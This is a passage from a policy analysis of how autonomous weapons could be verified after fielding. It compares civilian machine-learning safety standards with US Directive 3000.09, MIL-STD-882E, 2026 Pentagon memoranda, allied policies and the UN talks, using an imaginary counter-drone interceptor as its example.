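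Even so, DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any of its levels. Confidence in the software comes from following a disciplined process, which depends on written requirements for what the software does. A neural network's behaviour is determined by millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The interceptor's model runs the same code for nearly any image, so a test that exercises all of the code may still miss the heron case.

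SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, formed a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee planned to start with models that engineers train before installation and that do not learn in flight. The guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency that Chance and colleagues describe is also limited, covering only machine learning that assists a person. Aviation therefore has a detailed method for rechecking conventional code, but its method for the machine learning that would recognise an autonomous weapon's targets is much newer.

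The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, is broader and looser. Its four headings are govern, map, measure and manage, and the last calls for monitoring after deployment, with arrangements for incident response, human override, change management and withdrawal from service. Use of the framework is voluntary, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so a weapons programme could follow every part of it while accepting any level of risk it chose.

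### Crash reports and pre-approved changes

Two American regulators go further than these documents because they can compel companies to act. The first is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to Cummings, any company that operates autonomous vehicles on public roads must tell the agency about crashes that happen while the automation is engaged. The agency publishes these reports, so outsiders can look for patterns that a company has missed or does not want to discuss. It can also open an investigation and require a recall. Waymo had to recall its whole fleet in 2025 because its cars kept driving around stopped school buses, although nobody had been hurt. Crash reports cannot give a failure rate by themselves, because they do not include the number of miles driven without a crash.

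The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has come closest to solving the problem of frequent updates. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an approved device. In December 2022, Congress created an exception that lets the manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The protocol includes the criteria that a new version has to meet. The manufacturer can release a change without another application if it follows the plan and the new version meets the criteria.

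For the interceptor, such a plan might allow engineers to retrain the recognition model on new pictures taken at dusk. Before release, the new version would have to pass a fixed test, such as the 5,000 scenarios imagined in the first section. Any other change, or a failed test, would send the weapon back for a full review. This would give an inspector a pass mark set in advance, which neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800 provides. But the FDA approves these criteria product by product, and no general standard contains them.

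The commercial sector has more than the "certain guidelines" mentioned in the 2020 article. Companies have explicit duties after release, and in some industries a regulator enforces them. But the article still overstates the contrast between civilian and military practice, because the main civilian documents on machine-learning software do not define an acceptable result either. A weapons programme that adopted them in full would gain a procedure but would have to set its own thresholds for acceptable results.

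### When harm is the purpose

Civilian safety standards define harm in ways that do not fit weapons. UL 4600 counts damage to property and injury to people as losses, so an interceptor that destroys an attacking drone as intended has caused a loss. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions, but a weapon can cause terrible harm without malfunctioning, by hitting what its designers meant it to hit.

The definition of loss is one of the easier obstacles to remove. A weapons standard could define a loss as harm to anyone or anything the commander did not intend to attack, or as harm from an attacker that the weapon should have stopped. UL 4600 allows such a change because, as Koopman and Widen explain, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. They consider the existing definitions too narrow even for cars and would like them to cover a robotaxi that injures nobody but blocks a fire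 engine.

It is harder to decide how to weigh the two kinds of loss against each other. Suppose that 1,000 hostile drones and 200 friendly ones approach the base in a year. At one setting, the interceptor fires at four friendly drones and lets ten attackers through. At a stricter setting, it fires at one friendly drone and lets 40 attackers through. Car makers face a milder version of this choice, since a car that brakes for every shadow will be hit from behind, but both errors lead to traffic accidents, which can be compared on one scale. The right setting for the interceptor depends on what the base is protecting, who else is in the air and what the law of armed conflict permits. No civilian standard offers a rule for choosing that setting, and a military standard could at most require someone to make the choice explicitly and record it.

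### Operating conditions and the missing safe state

Under civilian standards, a vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off the road in heavy snow. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce the limits of this domain itself, and respond safely when a sudden change in conditions puts it outside them.

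The interceptor's crew can write down such limits too, but the attackers choose when to attack. If the weapon performs badly at dusk and the commander switches it off then, dusk becomes the best time to attack. Most of the remedies that Ratiu and colleagues list narrow the conditions of use, and each of these would weaken the base's defence in a way the enemy could discover. A force on the offensive has more freedom because it can hold back a loitering munition until the weather and terrain match the conditions it was tested in.

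A driverless car that cannot cope can usually pull over and stop, but Koopman and Widen show that this fallback is less safe than it sounds. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often by stopping in the wrong place. On another occasion, a concert overloaded the mobile network, and vehicles that lost their connection were stranded on a street unrelated to the concert. In the worst case, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then lost track of her and carried out its fallback, pulling over to the kerb with her underneath. The manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet, according to Cummings, and caused much of her injury.

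For the interceptor, holding fire is the equivalent of a car pulling over. It protects friendly drones and passing civilian aircraft but leaves everyone on the base exposed to the attack. Weapons that defend people against an attack in progress therefore have no safe state. A loitering munition that aborts and comes down in an empty field does reach something close to one, at least for civilians.

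Aviation is a better model here than road traffic, because neither an airliner in flight nor an interceptor defending a base can safely stop when something goes wrong. Aircraft engineers treat the loss of a vital function as a hazard in its own right and install independent backups. A base could keep a second weapon of a different design, or a gun crew, to take over when the interceptor's confidence is low. A standard could require the programme to test that handover after every update.

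### An enemy who reads the indicators

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. UL 4600 also covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks such as damage to sensors, and it requires a security plan, although it leaves the details of information security to other standards. Robotaxis and weapons both face deliberate attacks, but the threat to weapons is far greater because it comes from an organised enemy rather than from saboteurs whom the police can deal with.

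An enemy can undermine the indicators in particular. They give warning when small failures accumulate before a large one, as they tend to do in traffic. An enemy who finds a paint scheme that the interceptor cannot recognise has good reason not to use it in minor raids, so the indicator may first cross its threshold during the attack in which forty drones get through. The enemy could also provoke harmless false alarms until the indicator crossed its threshold and the rules obliged the base to switch the weapon off. Civilian standards barely address an opponent who manipulates the safety process itself, because the people who wrote them had no reason to expect one.

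Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, reached a similar view of autonomous systems in general after workshops in 2019 and 2020. They concluded that assurance is useful only in its intended context and is "not once and for all". They also noted that the environment may contain adversaries, and called for a major rethink of assurance rather than attempts to adapt existing practices. Their conclusions are expert judgement and do not rest on any trial of those practices on a weapon.

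### Too few engagements to learn from

Field indicators work well for cars because a fleet produces data on every trip. The interceptor produces plenty of data on how often it mistakes friendly drones for hostile ones, but hardly any on how often it misses attackers. If 20 friendly drones fly past each day and the model labels all of them correctly, the crew will have 3,000 correct results after five months. By the rule in the previous section, that supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000, provided the flights are independent and resemble future ones. But if only 50 hostile drones attack each year, collecting enough data to support the same rate for missed attackers would take 60 years.

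If a hundred bases pooled their records for the same software version, they would need only about seven months. This is a strong argument for a common record of engagements across all units that use a weapon. Even then, engineers may update the software several times before the count is complete.

### The supervisor whom the standards leave out

Civilian standards fit autonomous weapons worst in their treatment of human supervision, which matters most when an operator has a veto. The hazard ratings in ISO 26262 include the driver's ability to control the situation, which presupposes someone at the wheel. Koopman and Widen call using that factor for uncrewed vehicles potentially problematic. UL 4600, by contrast, assumes operation without human supervision. It excludes a human driver's vigilance and ability to take over control, and covers only whether the vehicle performs its side of a handover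 properly.

The operator of a supervised interceptor does not steer it but must monitor it. A programme could follow UL 4600 faithfully and complete a safety case without assessing whether that operator can recognise a wrong target in eight seconds. ISO 21448 addresses some of this gap, since it applies to partly automated cars whose drivers must keep watch, and to remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions. But a driver who takes over can look through the windscreen, while the interceptor's operator may see only what the weapon's own sensors and software display. An error in the model can therefore distort both the weapon's decisions and the operator's judgement.

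### Secrecy and the lack of an outside authority

Crash reports and recalls work because the authority that receives the reports does not sell the cars. The body that judges a weapon's safety, however, usually belongs to the government that ordered the weapon and may urgently need it. Cummings writes that armed forces are not open about performance problems with AI on the battlefield, which makes it hard for policymakers to decide where to set limits.

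Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who read in a public report that the interceptor fails at dusk would know when to attack, so armed forces cannot simply adopt civilian crash reporting for weapons. A classified register that all programmes and test teams could consult would preserve most of the benefit for engineers. The public, and allied governments without access, would still have to trust the armed force's account of its own results. Partial disclosure might help. For instance, an armed force could publish the number of engagements that hit an unintended target but withhold the technical cause.

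The EU's AI Act deliberately excludes military systems, although it contains many of the duties that a continuous standard for weapons would need. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, unless the system continues to learn and the provider specified the change in advance, an exception that resembles the FDA's plans. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The recitals justify this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by the view that international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

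The exclusion depends on purpose. If a company sold the interceptor's recognition model to both an airport and an air force, the Act could cover the civilian use but would not cover the version that controls a launcher. An armed force can voluntarily adopt the duties the Act lists, but nobody can enforce them against it under this law.

### The case for borrowing from civilian practice

None of these objections shows that weapons need an entirely separate science of safety. UL lists lightweight drones among the products its standard covers, allows developers to combine it with the US military's system-safety standard, and has experts in military systems on its panel. UL also took its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, according to Koopman and Widen.

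The fullest argument for learning from civilian experience comes from Cummings, a former Navy pilot and one of the organisers of the workshops behind *Assured Autonomy*. She uses an earlier analysis of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023, which sorted them into four types:

| Type of crash | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? | Possible counterpart in the interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
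| Possible false detection: the car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there | 50% | No | It fires at a bird or a reflection |
| Poor response to unexpected actions by others | 33% | No | It mishandles a new enemy manoeuvre |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes | It overlooks an attacker |
| Planning error after correct detection | 7% | Yes | It recognises the attacker and wastes its shot |

Five crashes in six therefore belonged to types that, by Cummings's account, developers discovered only after they had put the cars on real roads. These figures are shares of crashes and do not measure how often the cars crashed. The largest category, false detections, is also partly inferred from cars that braked for no visible reason and were hit from behind. Human drivers are hit from behind too, in about 30 per cent of their crashes. But whatever the exact percentages, the developers' list of likely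 failures was still badly incomplete after years of testing and simulation.

Cummings concludes from this that governments should invest in physical test ranges for autonomous weapons, and could split the cost with companies and allies. They should also share what they learn. Airlines and manufacturers solved many problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s because they exchanged accident reports, whereas competing self-driving companies keep their best practices to themselves. The comparison shows that secrecy slows learning even when no enemy is involved.

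She also warns against relying on a supervisor to make up for weak testing. She writes that all self-driving companies use remote staff to interpret difficult scenes for the car or take over the driving. Her conclusion that no real self-driving car exists is overstated, because occasionally advising a vehicle differs from continuously controlling it. Either way, a car can wait for remote help, but many weapons move too fast for anyone to provide it, so they depend more on testing before and between uses.

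Cummings asks the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to replace "vague, high-level guidelines" with specific test protocols, and she does not claim that current standards are enough. Her position is compatible with the call for a rethink in *Assured Autonomy* if one separates procedure from content. Weapons programmes can adopt much of the civilian procedure for arguing safety, recording versions and reacting to evidence from the field, but they will have to write their own scenarios, thresholds and rules for dealing with an enemy.

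| Matter | Verdict | What it means for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of electronic faults (ISO 26262) | Transfers | A frozen camera is as detectable in a launcher as in a car |
| Structured safety case (UL 4600) | Transfers | The programme argues its case for a stated use and keeps it up to date |
| Field data tied to a software version (UL 4600) | Transfers | An old version's record cannot stand in for a new one's |
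| Repeat verification after a change (DO-178C) | Transfers for conventional code | Learned models need additional methods |
| Definitions of harm and loss | Needs changing | Losses include unintended targets and attackers that get through |
| Pre-approved change plans (FDA) | Needs changing | A fast route is needed for changes that nobody foresaw |
| Limits on operating conditions | Needs changing | The enemy may choose the conditions, above all against a defender |
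| Safe state | Needs changing | Independent backups, as in aircraft, where holding fire is dangerous |
| Human supervision | Needs changing | Tests must include an operator with seconds to use a veto |
| Crash reporting and recall | Needs changing | A classified register, with an authority independent of the buyer |
| An enemy who hides weaknesses or triggers the safety rules | No civilian counterpart | Field indicators may give no warning, or a false one |
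| Weighing wrong targets against missed attackers in war | No civilian counterpart | Commanders and lawyers must set and record the balance |

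## What do military rules require after fielding, and which standards are missing?

Since 2012, the American Directive 3000.09 has required armed forces to retest autonomous weapons after changes. That duty already existed when Firlej and Taeihagh wrote, and the directive's 2023 version kept it in different words. Their claim that no specific standard governs continuous verification therefore holds only if nobody has turned the duty into criteria that an inspector could apply. The imaginary interceptor defends a base under an operator's supervision, so it needs no senior review, but the directive's testing duties still apply to it.

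### Retesting after a change

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires the armed service to collect data on the weapon after initial operational testing, which normally takes place before full production. The service must also put any further change through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use the best means the department has, with automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible.

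This is easy to apply to the interceptor's veto. The specification allows half a second between the veto and the abort, so testers can time it again after every update. Recognition of friendly drones is harder, because the directive does not define a critical safety feature and the programme has to decide whether recognition counts as one. If it does, testers need to know how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Suppose the old model mistakes 0.5 per cent of friendly drones for attackers and the new one 0.8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the team needs roughly 9,000 trials of each version. A computer could run them quickly on stored images, but live trials of one version would take about 15 months at 20 a day. The directive does not specify the acceptable loss of accuracy or the number of trials.

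The Department of Defense's 2012 text was stricter about method. It required a regression test of the software after any change, and the 2023 text replaced this with the "best-available" means. The 2023 text also provides for retesting "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees operational tests. The better reading is that the director decides what form a retest takes, not whether a change needs one, because a separate clause without that condition obliges each armed service to test any changes after initial operational testing.

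The directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes that a unit uses in operations, and such a prototype could be in service before its initial operational test. The general duties of testing and monitoring would cover it, but the clause on changes, read literally, would not, so there may be a gap early in its service.

### Operating states and the transition matrix

In the directive, an operating state is a variable or set of variables that describes the weapon's status. A state transition matrix shows how the weapon can move from one state to another. The interceptor might have six states: standby, searching, tracking, a countdown during which the operator can veto, firing, and safe. Its matrix would have 36 entries, which should show that the weapon can reach "firing" only from the countdown.

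If an update adds a seventh state for a dirty camera lens, the matrix grows to 49 entries, 13 of them new. When testers examine the new entries, they might discover that the weapon can go straight from the new state to firing, which skips the veto. The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires testers to identify any new states and, as the director instructs, run additional tests of the weapon's behavior in each. A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

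This works well for conventional software, but it can miss a change in a learned model. When engineers retrain the recognition model on pictures taken at dusk, all 36 entries stay the same. The weapon still moves from tracking to countdown to firing, but it may now fire at herons. If engineers instead counted the model's internal numbers as part of the weapon's status, almost every picture would create a new state, and nobody could test them all. The directive also requires testers to look for "other relevant changes", which could include a retrained model, but it does not explain how to judge relevance.

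### Monitoring the surroundings

A retest after each software change would not help if the enemy changed but the weapon did not. The 2012 text did not cover this case. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a duty to monitor, so that the armed service can identify when changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more testing. Before fielding, senior reviewers must also verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in the environment, the data inputs and how units use the weapon.

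These additions address much of the 2020 criticism, since they cover distribution shift and new enemy tactics as well as updates. In the earlier example of attackers who switched to attacking at dusk, a simple log of engagement times would have revealed the shift. But the directive does not specify how large a shift requires new tests, how often someone must check the log, or how soon the tests must follow. It requires designers to make it possible to switch off a weapon that shows unintended behaviour, but does not specify when a commander must do so.

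Commanders must also use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and operator training. Under a strict reading, the base commander could not rely on the interceptor at dusk if testers had never tried it then. In practice, the commander has to judge what "consistent" means, possibly with drones already on the way.

A modified weapon can also need a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval. An approval could work rather like the FDA's predetermined change control plan if it listed in advance the retraining that engineers may do and the tests that the retrained weapon must pass. The directive does not require that much detail. Outsiders also cannot check whether any approval contains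 it, because the department will not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, as a spokesperson confirmed in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The interceptor would not have such an approval, because the directive would only require its programme to document why the weapon is exempt.

### The offices responsible for standards

In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the Under Secretary responsible for acquisition had principal oversight of "the establishment and enforcement of standards" for testing, safety and reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had the same role for operational test standards, including those for testing any changes after the initial operational test. So the department had ordered an official to oversee the kind of standard that Firlej and Taeihagh could not find eight years later.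 This supports their claim about the gap and shows that the Pentagon had recognised the need before they did.

The Department of Defense divided the work differently in 2023:

- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability assessment. The same official oversees the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons.
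- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for operational testing, including tests of later changes, and establishes standards for collecting data after fielding and for monitoring by programmes.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on how to test the AI in a weapon.

The new text no longer mentions enforcement of standards. It adds a promising duty to establish minimum thresholds, but lists it among priorities for research and development, next to the development of new test methods. This suggests that the department thought the thresholds still required research. So far as public documents show, it has not issued any.

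The directive is also less concrete about AI than about the rest of the weapon. The Under Secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every element that does not use AI, such as the interceptor's launcher. For AI, such as the model that chooses the interceptor's targets, the directive calls for them only to implement the department's ethical principles, one of which is that systems should be reliable and tested throughout their life cycles.

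### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 policy, testing and training would "ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against opponents who adapt. The 2023 policy replaced "ensure" in this statement with "provide sufficient confidence," which more accurately describes what a test can do. The new wording does not clearly weaken the policy, because the department kept "ensure" in the section on testing.

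A statement of confidence needs both a failure rate and a confidence level, and the directive specifies neither, so very different test results could pass as "sufficient". If the interceptor completes 160 engagements without a failure, its programme can claim with 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. After 30,000 engagements without a failure, the programme can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

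Unlike civilian standards, the directive defines failure in a way that suits weapons. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Programmes have to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department adds that this does not mean a weapon that never fires. Attacking the wrong target and missing an attacker therefore both count as failures. The definition does not specify what level is acceptable or which official decides.

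The 2023 revision added a monitoring duty after fielding. Two assessments of the revision undervalue that change, though they fit the rules on which weapons the United States may build. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" to Breaking Defense and other reporters, and explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

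### What an urgent waiver removes

Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive, three senior officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive their review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent operational need. In that review, they would have checked that test plans existed and, before fielding, that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions. A waiver removed this check, but the duty to test, set out in a different part of the directive, still applied. Firlej and Taeihagh therefore go too far when they also claim that officials could waive the testing.

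The Department of Defense's 2023 text also lets a waiver cover the senior review and the approvals but leaves the section on testing in force. The new waiver is broader in one respect, because it lacks the 2012 clause's express exception for the legal review. A separate clause still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so a waiver removes only the senior officials' confirmation that one has taken place.

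A waiver could still weaken testing. An armed service under pressure would judge its own tests, and nobody above it would have to confirm that a monitoring regime existed. The interceptor is exempt, so these conditions apply to it permanently.

### The update ordered in 2026

By 2026, senators and Pentagon officials agreed that the directive was out of date. Military Times reported that Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often. The administration was then seeking $55 billion for the Pentagon's working group on autonomy, up from $225 million.

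The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), still gave the January 2023 text unchanged.

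Annual reviews would weaken the argument in the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems that metrics in policy become outdated. A department that revises its directive every year could also revise the thresholds. But a programme that develops a weapon over five years might then face five versions of the rules.

A new edition of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, suggests that human supervision may become looser. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the edition envisages a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage concerns the future and does not change any testing requirement, but the less a person does before each shot, the more the weapon's safety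 depends on testing. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not introduce them.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The interceptor would also fall under a newer order. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Approval authorities must treat delay as a risk in itself, accept test results from other services, and issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. If they reject a request, they must send a signed explanation to a joint task force. The summary mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. The department later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone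 guidance*.

The armed services may repeat a weapon's safety review for the "same system, configuration and use case" only if a material change has introduced a new risk, according to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If a retrained recognition model counts as a new configuration, this restriction does not apply. Otherwise, somebody has to establish that retraining created a new risk before another review can take place. Engineers retrain a model because they expect it to improve, and would often learn only by testing it that it had become worse at recognising birds. The services would then often need the review's findings to justify holding the review.

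There is a good case for the memorandum, because a base without an interceptor is undefended and a second review of an identical weapon for the same use adds little. Sharing test data between services also helps with the shortage of engagements described earlier. The memorandum concerns approvals and reviews, so the directive's duty to retest weapons after changes still applies. But the directive sets no deadline for retesting, while the memorandum sets firm deadlines for approval, such as sending a request to the secretary's office if it goes unanswered for 30 days.

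### The military's system-safety standard

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to design and verify autonomous weapons in accordance with MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 standard for system safety. Of the military documents, this standard comes closest to what Firlej and Taeihagh were looking for. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, so destroying an intended target does not count as one. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from frequent to improbable. A matrix combines these ratings into a risk level, and the higher the level, the more senior the official who must accept the risk.

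An appendix suggests defining a "remote" event as one with a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand, and an "improbable" event as anything rarer. If the interceptor shot down a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 engagements, the hazard would be catastrophic and remote, which the matrix rates as serious. To lower the rating, the programme would have to show that this happens less than once in a million engagements. On test evidence alone, that would take about three million engagements without a failure.

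Because engineers can rarely calculate how often software will fail, the standard classifies software by how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how much control the software has. Software that autonomously controls a dangerous function and could cause a catastrophe is in the highest class. Software in this class requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. This approach resembles that of DO-178C in aviation and has the same weakness with learned models.

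The standard continues to apply after fielding. The programme office has to keep a record of hazards throughout the weapon's life and take account of mishap data and changes in hardware, software, users and missions. If a known hazard proves more serious than assessed, an official has to accept the revised risk formally, which an inspector could check. The standard leaves the programme to decide what evidence to use in estimating a new probability, and this is the hardest part for a retrained model. It also offers little guidance on missed attackers, because damage that an enemy inflicts is not a mishap of the weapon.

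### The manual and the guidebooks

The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems turns some of the directive's general duties into procedures that testers must follow. An inspector could check whether a test team had followed them, for instance whether it had used data the developers had not seen. The programme's requirements and test plan still determine how well the weapon has to perform. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan for major programmes and others under the director's oversight. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI. A weapon that used either would still have to undergo the testing that the directive requires, but without the manual's procedures.

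In 2025 the department published separate guidebooks on developmental testing for AI-enabled systems and for autonomous systems. They add practical methods for testing components, whole systems and new versions, but neither is binding. In the guidebook on autonomous systems, the department acknowledges that measures of how people and these systems perform together are immature. This is a serious gap for the interceptor, whose operator has eight seconds to use a veto. Testers can time the operator's reactions, but they have no accepted measure of whether the operator and the weapon together perform well enough.

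Some of the department's AI commitments have even less force than its directives. A 2021 memorandum contains six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of AI projects for the US Government Accountability Office, told the radio station KJZZ (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that the memorandum is "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that programmes should implement it.

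A software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 sets firmer requirements. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat code written by AI tools as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. The approval and the record are criteria an inspector could check, although they concern how a team works and not how the weapon performs. The rules would apply if an AI tool rewrote the interceptor's launch code. It is less clear that they would apply if engineers retrained its recognition model on new pictures, since no AI tool would have written code.

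Congress may also change who does the testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of early October 2026, only the Senate version contained this provision. A command that tested the weapons it was responsible for introducing would have a reason to pass them. Published thresholds would then matter more, because outsiders could check the results against them.

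### Legal review and its dependence on tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of US autonomous weapons.

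A lawyer who reviews a rifle can learn most of what matters from its ammunition and accuracy, because a soldier chooses the target. In the interceptor, software chooses the target, so the lawyer needs test results to decide whether, and in which conditions, the weapon can distinguish attackers from civilian aircraft. If nobody tested the weapon at dusk, the lawyer has no basis for approving its use then. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, and a lawyer cannot derive one from the law alone, because the law also requires commanders to take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage in each attack.

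A legal review that depends on test evidence can become outdated when the evidence does. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required legal reviews of autonomous weapons without mentioning changes, while its 2023 text requires them for an intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification". In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross also advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it. Neither the 2023 text nor the guide distinguishes modifications that matter legally from routine updates.

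One proposal is to make the legal assessment iterative. Lawyers would join the programme early, state which facts they need from the tests, approve the weapon for defined conditions, and review it again when an update or new field data changed those facts. For the interceptor, they might approve daytime use on the condition that the review reopens if the rate of misidentified civilian aircraft rises above an agreed level. This would turn a general legal duty into something testers could measure. Repeated reviews would take time, however, since software teams may release updates every week and few lawyers can interpret the test data. Under the counter-drone memorandum, legal reviews of such weapons should also generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. That may be enough if the programme supplies good evidence, but it leaves little time to ask for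 further tests.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

America's allies have adopted similar principles. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares their wording on human supervision. The United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936, its Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI (current version November 2024). A related British document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility.

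All these phrases depend on the word "appropriate" or a similar word. An inspector who watched the interceptor's operator face eight drones in eight seconds could not tell from these phrases whether one second per drone was enough. The policy is deliberately flexible because it has to cover both an interceptor and a logistics program, but it therefore needs more specific standards beneath it.

The documents are not equally binding. The ministry has published part of JSP 936 as a directive, which binds its organisations and can therefore compel a British programme to act. NATO's principles are a political commitment that each member carries out through its own rules. They include a promise to test and assure AI throughout its life cycle, using established NATO or national certification procedures. That promise is useful only where a procedure suits the weapon. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial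 Intelligence Review Board began to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, which suggests that the members considered the existing procedures insufficient.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military projects, has found that universal certification standards are lacking. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap because it excludes systems for exclusively military use. Without a common standard, it is harder for allies to share test results. If Germany and Poland bought the same interceptor but tested it against different thresholds, each would have to repeat some of the other's work before relying on its results, and an update that passed in one country could fail in the other.

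### The United Nations talks

States discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. The principles repeat the duty to review new weapons and recommend assessing and mitigating risks during design, development, testing and deployment. They are not binding and contain no test criteria.

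The group's later mandate was to formulate the elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026. The Cove's comparison mentions a joint statement from September 2025, in which 42 states told the group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text. The group works by consensus, so a small number of opponents can block an agreement that most states want.

A treaty could require states to retest autonomous weapons after significant changes, including states whose internal rules are unknown. The detailed criteria would be better placed in technical standards that experts could revise, because amending a treaty takes years. Those standards would need separate criteria for different types of weapon, since a threshold suited to an interceptor over a military base would not suit a loitering munition over a town. Secrecy would still make it hard to check whether states complied.

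| Duty and document | Measurable criterion | What triggers a new check | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest changes (Directive 3000.09, 2023) | Critical safety features must not degrade; no definition or permitted loss | Any change after initial operational testing | Binding within the department; an urgent waiver does not remove it |
| Test new operating states (same directive) | A list of states and transitions, but no pass mark | A new or revised state; a changed matrix may require a test of the whole weapon | Binding, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation instructs |
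| Monitor the weapon and its surroundings (same directive) | "Sufficient confidence", without a figure | Changes in design or environment that call for more testing | Binding within the department |
| Set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability (same directive) | No published threshold found | None stated | Binding on the responsible Under Secretary |
| Repeat the senior review (same directive) | The weapon must "substantially differ" from the approved one | A change outside the scope of the approval | Binding, but open to waiver and not applicable to supervised base defence |
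| Manage hazards (MIL-STD-882E) | A risk matrix with suggested probabilities; for software, mainly required work | Changes in hardware, software, users or missions; new mishap data | Binding through the directive and contracts |
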